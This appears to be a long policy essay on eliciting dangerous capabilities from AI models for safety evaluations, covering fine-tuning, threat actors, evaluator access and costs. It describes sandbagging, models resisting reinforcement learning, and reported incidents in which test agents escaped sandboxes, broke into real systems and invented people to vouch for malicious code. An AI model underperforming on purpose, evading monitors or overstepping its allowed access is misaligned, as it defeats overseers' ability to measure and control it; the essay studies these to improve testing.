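These results matter for a rule only if models built to hide an ability resemble models that might come to hide one. In nearly all the evidence for sandbagging, the researchers supplied the motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes the study that named the behaviour, in which a system prompt told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In another experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform, a strategy it had worked out itself.

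More recent work has the same limit. The system prompt in *Propensities Please* includes the model's goal, a warning that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would lead to its modification, and the conclusion that it should covertly underperform. The researchers then check the model's answers to questions it had answered correctly without any mention of such an evaluation. This avoids the problem of not knowing the model's true score, but it tests what a model does when given a reason to sandbag, not whether such a reason would arise in practice.

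Anthropic found no clear sign of deliberate sandbagging when it reviewed transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8. That is some reassurance, though the blue team also found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Cedar's case is different because the red team had trained it directly to imitate a weaker model, so it never had to reason about whether to fail.

A real sandbagger could be either easier or harder to deal with than a password-locked model. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, think a real sandbagger would probably have to work out when and how to hold back, and that someone reading its reasoning might notice. In a practice game, the blue team easily caught a model trained using instructions to underperform, because it made obviously intentional errors. But a model that holds back for its own reasons might adapt to attempts to elicit its full capability, which a password-locked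 model can't do.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that the hidden ability in their models was probably easy to elicit, because they had trained the models to be good at the task before locking them. Abilities that a model has never had occasion to show may be harder to elicit. They also found that very small models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later, though all of them eventually unlocked and the number of demonstrations stayed small. None of these experiments used a recent reasoning model. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt such a model's distinctive style of reasoning, which might lower its score.

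The best reply is that the mechanism behind the underperformance may not matter much. Redwood Research argues that training should remove almost any underperformance that raises the error on the training examples. If it does so for several quite different kinds of models built to underperform, there is less reason to fear that a naturally underperforming model would be an exception. But the kinds tested so far have not been very different, since most are password locks on a handful of open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

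Redwood Research also thinks that prompting a helpful-only model is enough if the evaluator can show that sandbagging is unlikely. Evidence might be that the model can't devise a sandbagging strategy, that its scores follow the trend from earlier models, or that it doesn't fail easy tasks while solving hard ones. Sandbagging on only a few tasks may produce an unusual pattern of scores that reveals it, and ordinary training will probably correct sandbagging on many tasks.

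This route has become harder to rely on. When Redwood Research wrote the post, it judged that models could barely reason about this kind of deception. Taylor and colleagues have since cited experiments in which frontier models recognised they were being tested, adjusted their scores to match those of less capable systems, and schemed in invented scenarios. Cedar also shows that a model can achieve a smooth profile, at least with specific training. A developer could still make the argument for a particular model, but only with current evidence about that model.

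### What fine-tuning can still miss

Fine-tuning can fall short even when the model isn't scheming, and Redwood Research worries more about these ordinary failures than about a model that sabotages its own training. Good demonstrations can take a lot of expert time to produce. One transcript unlocked Cedar on a reasoning puzzle, but demonstrating a month-long cyber operation would take a team of experts a month. If a developer can produce only a few such demonstrations, training may stop before it has brought out the ability.

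With few tasks, the result also depends heavily on how they are split. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, and the model holds back on just one, such as colluding with another copy of itself. Half of all random splits put that task in the test set, so training never addresses the problem. With 500 tasks and underperformance on three of them, a random split still leaves all three out of the training set about one time in eight. Even when one of them is in the training set, it contributes so little to the total error that training may not correct the underperformance.

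The best strategy for a model may also be unlike anything a person would demonstrate. Redwood Research mentions RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts would learn to check less often and might do worse. The problem is more serious if a model is better than people at the task, since nobody could then demonstrate performance as good as the model's. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with Llama-7B suggest that a model that learns from a weaker teacher may perform well below its own ability.

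Fine-tuning can also miss abilities that a model acquires while it works. An agent might learn over a month of work on someone's network by building up notes or an internal memory. It may have this ability to learn only because it generalised from training runs that lasted days. Developers can't easily train on month-long runs, so if the agent held the ability back, they would have no good way to train it to stop. Password-locked models can't help here, because researchers must bring out an ability before they can build a model that hides it.

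Demonstrations may also fail because models can often tell their own text from someone else's by roughly predicting which words they would have chosen. A scheming model might imitate the demonstrations during training, then underperform again when it writes its own answers in the test. Redwood Research suggests having people finish parts of the model's own attempts at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

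Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the model on its own attempts, but a scheming model could choose not to try the best strategies so that training never rewards them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can make models that resist reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the ability. Redwood Research notes that in other cases, people may be able to help by suggesting a strategy and checking whether the model follows it.

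Prompt format can matter as much as fine-tuning. Chapman (2024), in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the next move in chess games. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard notation, while others gave the same information as a conversation, with each player's moves in alternating messages. Before any fine-tuning, about 5% of moves were illegal with the best prompt, compared with a little over 25% with the worst of the prompts that almost always produced a move in a valid form.

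Chapman then fine-tuned the model separately with each prompt, on the same training data. The prompts that used a single block ended up with nearly the same performance despite their different wording. The prompts that used alternating messages stayed clearly worse at making legal moves. A related version of the model, built to continue text instead of to chat, made illegal moves only about 0.1% to 0.25% of the time without fine-tuning, and none of the fine-tuned chat versions matched it. An evaluator who fine-tuned carefully but only with alternating messages would have reported a limit that the model could exceed with a different layout.

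Commenters on the post objected that its title claimed too much. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in the standard notation, so chess may be unusually sensitive to format. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have changed the model only slightly, and more training might have closed the gap. One commenter added that intensive fine-tuning may still elicit ability more efficiently than intensive prompting. That claim is weaker than saying fine-tuning sets an upper limit, but it is probably enough to justify a rule. The objections are fair about the size of the effect, but a score from a single format is still unreliable because an evaluator can't know in advance whether the task is like chess.

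### When a fine-tuned score supports an inability claim

Redwood Research breaks the argument for a fine-tuned score into steps that an evaluator can check. A model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, or training has nothing to correct. That underperformance must raise the error or lower the reward, and the training must be strong enough to remove it.

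Oak shows how strict the first of these has to be. Each kind of task covered by the inability claim needs its own training examples, which must closely resemble the test without giving away its solutions. A claim about hacking needs training on hacking, and good results after training on general programming don't count. A developer with only a handful of dangerous tasks should make sure the training set includes every type instead of relying on a random split.

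Demonstrations should also be at least as skilled as the best performance the evaluators want to rule out, so training on the model's own earlier attempts is weak evidence of an upper limit. If nobody can provide such demonstrations, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead, as long as they can judge the results reliably and the model already succeeds occasionally. If the model never succeeds, a flat reward curve shows only that the training had no successes to reinforce.

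The evaluators should also fine-tune with several prompt formats and more than one recipe, give the trained model the best tools and scaffolding available, and compare it with the untrained model under good prompting, since training can make a model worse. They should report the highest score, confirmed on tasks they didn't use to choose it. That score should have stopped rising as they added data, although a different method could still raise it sharply.

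Finally, evaluators can test the procedure on a copy of the same model in which an ability of similar difficulty has been hidden. Ideally, a separate team hides it in several ways. If the procedure recovers only 70% of the known performance gap, a score just below the danger threshold is weak evidence that the model's true capability is below it. If the procedure recovers the whole gap, the evaluators have direct evidence that their methods work on this model, but only for the kinds of hiding they tested.

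These conditions are realistic for short tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a flaw in a program. They are much harder to meet for open-ended work like research, where demonstrating perfect performance may be infeasible, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. For an agent that would learn on the job for weeks, no current form of fine-tuning supports a confident claim that the model lacks an ability, so a developer would need either a generous safety margin or safeguards that work even if the model has it.

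## Which threat actors can fine-tune a model

A score from a fine-tuned model can meet all these conditions and still exaggerate the danger, because the people likely to misuse the model may have no way to train it. Premise 4 is that they can train it or get the same result another way. Whether that is true depends on what access they have to the model and what they could do with it.

As UK AISI notes, attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. An attacker needs subject knowledge both to write good prompts and to judge the answers, and fine-tuning requires more of it. A skilled programmer who knows no biology could train a model to stop refusing biology questions, but would struggle to teach it laboratory skills because they couldn't tell a sound protocol from one that only looks sound.

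None of this helps an attacker who has neither the weights nor a fine-tuning API, so access comes first.

### Five kinds of access

| Access | Who can fine-tune | What prompting alone may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the skill and computing power | The model without refusals, gains from task training, and methods that people invent later |
| Fine-tuning API | Paying customers, within the developer's limits | Whatever training gets past the developer's checks |
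| Closed model without such an API | The developer | Little, if evaluators prompt as well as attackers do |
| Stolen weights | The thief, and anyone who receives a copy | The same as for open weights |
| Insider access | Staff who can reach the weights or training systems | Gains from the developer's own training tools and helpful-only versions |

If a model's weights are public, threat actors can almost certainly fine-tune it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows that testing such a model with prompts alone can leave much about its capabilities uncertain. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 long tasks that involved building software exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often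 than other Chinese models. When CAISI tried public jailbreaks, the model's answers often became less detailed, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a lack of knowledge.

An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 doesn't need a jailbreak, because there are ways to remove the refusals from the model itself. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results "a lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed, so its results don't show how well the model would have answered the questions it refused.

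With a fine-tuning API, the trained model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can limit the training method, monitor the model and withdraw it. But an attacker who gets harmful training data past the developer's screening ends up with a version of the model that nobody has tested. Evaluators can look for this weakness by trying to get such data past the screening through the same API. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (online copy from the Future of Life Institute), which sets rules for the riskiest models, requires signatories to test their safeguards against pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks.

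If a closed model has no fine-tuning API, outsiders can change only the prompts, tools and scaffolding. A strong team of evaluators can therefore match them by prompting a helpful-only version of the model. If the developer later opens a fine-tuning service, it needs to test the model again, even if the model hasn't changed.

Someone who steals a closed model can fine-tune it as if it were open. NIST's draft on misuse separates unauthorised access, such as a break-in, from unauthorised use, such as abuse of access that the developer granted. It advises companies to consider how sophisticated potential thieves are, and to hold off developing a model whose safety depends on secrecy until they have made theft sufficiently unlikely. A company that has done this has some reason to leave thieves out of its elicitation plan.

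The company's security plan is a check on that reasoning. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. If the goal doesn't cover well-funded states, the company is conceding that a state might take the weights, so it can't consistently ignore states when deciding whose elicitation abilities to match.

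Some insiders may not need to steal a model, because they already have the weights, the company's training software and perhaps a helpful-only version. Testing with prompts therefore reveals less about what they could do than about what any other group could do. NIST raises the possibility that an employee could collaborate with an outside attacker, and suggests limiting who can access the weights or requiring two people to authorise access. Few people are in this position, and their colleagues would probably notice a large training run, but a run just long enough to remove refusals would be easier to hide.

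### What fine-tuning costs an attacker

The resources an attacker needs depend on what they want to add to the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of human language. Its developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on relatives of a virus species, then measured how well it predicted the sequences of that species, which it had not been trained on. After 50 training steps, which took 0.72 hours on one high-end graphics processor, it predicted them about as well as the harmless DNA from its original training.

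More distant viruses were much harder. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next larger group, 1,000 training steps reduced the model's prediction error by only about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. They also tested the model's predictions of how mutations affect a virus. After 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 hours, the average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect match.

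In the earlier comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on capture-the-flag tasks, a comparable processor cost less than $4.50 an hour. At that rate, the short run would cost about $3 and the long one about $130. Cheap training undid part of a safeguard, but it didn't produce a dangerous tool. In their summary of the study, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use.

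Without fine-tuning the model, the researchers also trained a simple predictor on its internal signals, and the predictor did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This method requires access to the weights but doesn't change them, so a rule that covered only fine-tuning would miss it.

The biological result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the ones in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments withstood much longer adversarial fine-tuning. The cost of fine-tuning a language model ranges from under $36 in the capture-the-flag comparison to the millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their worst-case attacker.

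There appears to be no public estimate of what it costs to fine-tune the largest open-weight models of 2026 for a dangerous task. The available figures are for running them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that one attempt at a long simulated network attack, limited to 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

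Hardware is another obstacle. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors, and training a model usually takes more memory than running it. An attacker with little money would probably choose a smaller model and accept some loss of ability. That loss shrinks with time. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 analysis showing that models that fit on consumer graphics processors matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

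### A novice or a state

The EU code's minimum is to match the elicitation abilities of "relevant" misuse actors, so a company has to decide who is relevant before it can decide how to test. The code limits its freedom to choose only novices, because the entries on cyber attacks and on biological and similar weapons cover models that significantly increase the harm an attack could do, as well as models that significantly lower the barriers for newcomers. Increased harm can also come from people who already have skills and money, so a signatory that tested only what a novice could get from the model would leave part of the listed risk unexamined.

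Fine-tuning a helpful-only model on expert data would measure abilities that a novice with access to a chat product can't reach. But prompting that model is too weak a test if a state might hold stolen weights, because the state can pay experts to write training examples and can run reinforcement learning for months.

The tasks also have to change with the actor. A novice may need help with steps that a state's specialists find routine, whereas the state might gain most from speed or from finding flaws that its staff would miss. NIST notes that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated searches for software vulnerabilities differently. It recommends a separate threat profile for each, covering the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's part in each task, and the harm.

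NIST asks evaluators to allow for an attacker's greater resources, and the size of that allowance also depends on which actor they consider. Suppose a model scores 45% with the evaluators' best prompting, and the danger threshold is 60%. If fine-tuning similar models suggests that a criminal group with the weights could add 10 points and a state with expert data could add 20, only the state would be expected to push the model past the threshold.

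| Threat actor | Evaluators' score | Allowance for the gap | Adjusted score | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chat product | 45% | None | 45% | Yes |
| Criminal group with the weights | 45% | 10 points | 55% | Yes |
| State with the weights and expert data | 45% | 20 points | 65% | No |

The same test supports an inability claim about the novice and the criminal group but not about the state. The outcome depends on the allowances, and someone has to fine-tune at least one comparable model to estimate them. An evaluator who never trains a model has little basis for choosing 10 points over 20. The problem is worst for the strongest actors. NIST acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time or niche expertise, and that realistic simulation may be too dangerous or unethical.

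### Whether one skilled person is enough

Most people who misuse AI models can't train one, but once a developer publishes the weights, one skilled person can train a modified version and post it online for everyone else. This is the usual answer to critics of a fine-tuning requirement, who can reasonably ask why tests should assume that misusers can train models. UK AISI warns that people can redistribute copies and run them on private systems where no one can monitor them, and that the developer can't reverse the release.

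The relevant question is then whether at least one capable person will publish a harmful version. If N people could do it, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 people are able to fine-tune the model and each has a 0.5% probability of doing so, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The developer also can't count only the people who have the skill at release, because training methods will improve and hardware will become cheaper while the weights remain available.

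This argument is stronger for removing refusals than for expert training. Many people want a model that never refuses, often for harmless reasons, so p is relatively high, and removing refusals takes no knowledge of weapons. Training on specialist weapons data would require someone who has that knowledge, is willing to risk prosecution and wants to share the result with strangers, so both N and p could be tiny. NIST suggests that platforms hosting models set terms of service and monitor for misuse, which could slow distribution, though private copies would survive. Evaluators of an open-weight model should therefore assume that everyone can get a version without refusals, but they need a more specific argument to assume that a novice can get one trained by weapons experts.

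Threat actors mostly can't fine-tune a closed model and then distribute it freely. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API can't post its weights, and the developer can shut the trained version down. The customer could let others use it for a time, but every request would still pass through the developer's systems. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model and leak it, but a state that steals a model to gain an advantage has reason to keep it to itself.

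### Closed models and the open-weight lag

An attacker who can't fine-tune the best closed model can fine-tune an open one. The risk this adds depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. That was about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

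In cybersecurity, UK AISI's July comparison put open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, but on simulated networks it matched only a model almost seven months older. The gap hasn't closed steadily, as Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based on the newer GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although the two were similar on its cyber tests. Public tests may therefore overstate open models' abilities in some fields.

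Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows roughly what an attacker could now start from. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. In 41 browser tasks, it never wrote an exploit that gave full control, while those models did so in 20 on average. But in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders, and its safeguards didn't stop it. According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since published the weights. Neither agency reported what fine-tuning would add.

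If an attacker can train a model that is only months behind, keeping a closed model's weights private delays misuse for only a limited time. Fine-tuning the closed model before release doesn't show how people could misuse it this month, since attackers will never train that model. But it gives the developer a rough preview of what attackers could get from training an open model once it catches up. UK AISI sees promise in elicitation as a low-cost way to forecast abilities. The preview would be imprecise, because the lag varies by field and may change. UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

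The open-weight lag also affects how much danger a closed model adds. NIST advises developers to compare a new model with the tools attackers already have. Suppose a closed model scores 60% on a dangerous task with good prompting, while an open one scores 50% with prompting and 58% after fine-tuning. The closed model adds 10 points for an attacker who can't fine-tune and 2 for one who can. If fine-tuning brought the open model to 62%, an attacker who can fine-tune would have no reason to use the closed one. A comparison that leaves out fine-tuning can overstate the danger a closed model adds.

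OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows that the comparison also matters for open releases. On the four SecureBio tests, the fine-tuned model scored only about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser, whose weights were already public. An attacker could train the DeepSeek model too, so a fair comparison would give both models the same training.

Researchers reported in 2026 that attackers can improve open-weight models by fine-tuning them on the outputs of closed models whose safeguards are still in place.

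Official testing doesn't always cover open models, which anyone can fine-tune. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

### When the model itself is the concern

The EU code also requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This risk involves no attacker whose elicitation abilities evaluators could match. A company with secure weights and no fine-tuning API could satisfy everything said so far about attackers without ever fine-tuning its model for a test. NIST's draft doesn't address this risk because it covers only deliberate misuse, not accidental harm.

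The case for fine-tuning has to come from how the model behaves during testing. A model might fail to show evaluators an ability that it then uses after release. The code's duty to guard against deception during testing covers this case, and in UK AISI's auditing game, fine-tuning on a single demonstration restored abilities that prompting had missed. Evaluators worried about this would fine-tune the model whether or not any outsider could.

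Skills that fine-tuning adds count when the worry is misuse, but testing what the released model might do unprompted calls for a different kind of training. Thousands of expert examples would produce a model that nobody plans to release, and its score could exaggerate the danger. It is better to train on a few demonstrations of a serious attempt and test the model with the tools and scaffolding it will have in use.

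The distinction weakens for models that can learn or train. The code's list of risk sources includes the ability to learn new tasks, self-improve and automate AI research. If an agent with access to computing power could fine-tune a copy of itself, evaluators would have to include the gains from that training in the test.

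## Access, time, cost and security for evaluators

Evaluators need access, time and money to include gains from fine-tuning in a test. Premise 5 is that they can get enough of all three at a proportionate cost. Developers who test their own models already have the weights and the training software. Outside evaluators can do only what the developer allows, which has usually meant sending prompts and reading the model's answers.

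### What each level of access permits

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it. The last column of the table shows which elicitation methods each level makes possible.

| Level | What the developer provides | Elicitation it permits |
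|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, and possibly a helpful-only version, snapshots from earlier in training, the model's written reasoning, and a switch to turn off external filters | Prompting, tools, scaffolding, longer runs and repeated attempts |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks each word, the probabilities behind its choices, and a view of some internal signals | Supervised task fine-tuning and training to remove refusals |
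| White-box | Full access to internal signals and gradients, and fine-tuning with a loss function that the evaluator writes | Activation steering, refusal ablation, and reinforcement learning to the evaluator's own design |

A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise, so an evaluator who can write one isn't limited to supervised fine-tuning.

None of these levels requires the developer to hand over the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer even white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on its servers, or can have the evaluators work on site. An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model can try any method without asking permission, but has to find the hardware to run it.

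Grey-box access also improves tests that involve no training. If a model picks the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2% of the time, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 13% chance of never seeing it, while one who can read the model's probabilities sees the 2% at once. Reading probabilities helps much less with agents, whose success depends on thousands of choices and on what their tools return.

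Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for a different reason. A model that can deceive and recognises a test may behave well only during the test. This supports looking inside the model at least as much as fine-tuning it, and an evaluator could have one kind of access without the other.

Charnock and colleagues define three "access levels" by model access, information and time, and match them to the standards in the EU code. Black-box access with minimal information is the least a signatory should offer, and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one. They reserve white-box access for cases such as a large increase in ability where the release decision depends on the evaluation. A developer that releases a much stronger model because outside evaluators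 found it unable to do harm fits that description.

On this reading, the code requires that outside evaluators get at least a helpful-only model, but not fine-tuning access. This seems to conflict with its separate requirement that testing match the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors, at least when those actors can train the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they relied only on public information about current practice. They also report a narrower recommendation in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, which is to give evaluators fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model.

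### What outside evaluators have received

METR had brief access to OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but conditions for its later work were better. In a 2025 evaluation mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an attestation lets an evaluator check its elicitation against that of a better-equipped team without seeing the team's data, though the evaluator has to take the developer's word.

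UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and o1 the following month. UK AISI doesn't say in its short summaries of the two tests whether the institutes trained the models. By September 2025, UK AISI reported in-depth access from Anthropic and OpenAI, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two companies also shared several versions of their classifiers, with their scores and known weaknesses. This access helps an evaluator attack the safeguards but does little to show what the model could do after further training.

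Even this privileged access can end before evaluators finish their work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration before the public release.

Fine-tuning of closed models by outsiders seems to have been rare. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They note that companies had offered supervised fine-tuning on custom data, but their example dates from 2023. METR trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning API for its 2024 study of post-training, and UK AISI said that year that it used fine-tuning for elicitation. These cases show that such training is possible, but they don't establish that it is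 a normal part of testing before release.

According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally. If the results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a government found a model harmless after fine-tuning it or after trying a few prompts.

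Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to fine-tune an open-weight model. Yet CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its refusals, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI included no information about fine-tuning. UK AISI did examine fine-tuning in October 2026, when it studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A government body can therefore do this work, so when it hasn't fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, the reason must be time, cost or the purpose of the test.

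### Twenty business days

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and at most about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No leading company appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days.

Twenty business days is four weeks, close to the month in which METR hoped a small team could carry out its elicitation guidelines. But those guidelines let a team improve scaffolding instead of training the model whenever it meets a real failure. Four weeks may be tighter for a team that has to fine-tune, because it must also collect training examples, check that they don't overlap with the test, train with more than one recipe and rerun the test on each version.

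Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build scaffolds to suit the model or repeat failed tests. In UK AISI's auditing game, the blue team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on the tasks that mattered.

A longer access window requires the developer to supervise the visitors for longer and may delay its product. It also doesn't guarantee a better test, because the developer may keep changing the model during those four weeks, so that the version the evaluators trained differs from the one it releases. Evaluators can reduce these problems by preparing early. They could build the training set and debug the whole process on an open-weight model or on the developer's previous release, then repeat the final steps on the new model. An evaluator that starts from nothing when access begins will probably manage only prompting,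 whatever the rules require.

### What the work costs

The price of running a demanding test is now easier to see. UK AISI's newest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

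Ten runs of the cheaper model would cost about $1,680. If an evaluator also trained three versions of it and ran each ten times at the same price, the total would be about $6,720. For the more expensive model, the total would rise from $4,290 to $17,160. These figures exclude training costs, which the developer would set for a closed model. For a mid-sized open model, the simple fine-tuning in the capture-the-flag comparison cost less than $36. None of these sums is large compared with the salaries of the people running the test.

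According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. Fine-tuning would add to that work, because the training tasks have to resemble the test closely. Building a second network for training could take months. Simpler exercises would take less time to build, but the training might not carry over to the test.

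The cost seems easier to justify when a team can spread it over several models. It can reuse a good training set for every later model as long as the tasks stay hard enough, but Zero Energy shows how quickly they can become too easy. Reinforcement learning would also save the cost of expert demonstrations, though it saves much less in biology, where checking an attempt may require a laboratory.

Evaluators with a fixed budget also have to trade fine-tuning against longer runs. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's July 2026 warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Recent agents have gained a lot from longer runs, while fine-tuning has added little to well-trained ones. An evaluator who had to spend part of the budget on training a cyber agent might therefore get a lower score than if it had run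 the original agent for longer. This is the best cost-based objection to a blanket fine-tuning requirement, but it is much weaker in fields where an agent can't check its own work.

Some of the spending is also unnecessary. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so they didn't need fine-tuning to show that they could. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and fine-tuning would help determine whether a model like that really lacks the ability.

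Providing access also takes up developers' staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people who know how to set up secure access for outsiders, and that those people may be too busy to do it. They suggest assigning one staff member to coordinate each evaluation and adopting a shared standard, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. Both measures seem feasible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

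### When the tests themselves caused harm

The security objection to fine-tuning is that training a model for a dangerous task makes it better at the task and more willing to do it. Charnock and colleagues list several risks of deeper access. Someone might leak the training data or the methods for bypassing safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to attack somebody. Even the probabilities that come with grey-box access could help a competitor work out the model's size and design.

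In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models for cyber ability and, according to The Indian Express, had given them broader capabilities than they would normally have. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in pursuit of the test's goal. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations. It blamed errors in a third party's test environment.

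Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI cyber exercise in late July, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

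The agents had not escaped, because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could use what a human attacker would use. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Staff noticed only when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and they stopped every run within an hour.

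All three organisations changed how they test:

- UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and began checking that the intended solution to each task works. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, the institute said that it could resume most of its evaluations.
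- Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and restarted them at the end of August. As Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, reported for Reuters, outside testers of models with reduced safeguards must now keep them in isolated systems with no internet by default, check the systems beforehand and watch throughout. A classifier halts the test if the model tries to get out.
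- OpenAI slowed its model development, moved sensitive work into stronger isolated environments and added AI systems to watch the agents. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* notes that company officials acknowledged open questions about one of the main remedies, which is to monitor the model's written reasoning. A model may not write down a plan to break the rules.

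These incidents are weak evidence against fine-tuning in particular. UK AISI names open internet access, disabled classifiers, a hard task and poor monitoring as causes in its case. A thorough prompting-only evaluation would have most of the same features, so banning fine-tuning would have prevented little.

Fine-tuning could still make such a test more dangerous. UK AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because earlier models with alignment training hadn't seemed to need that instruction. Further training can weaken that restraint, as the higher misalignment score of the helpful-only version of GPT-4o suggests. Someone also has to guard or delete the fine-tuned copy after the test. But an evaluator can train and test a model on capture-the-flag exercises without connecting it to anything outside.

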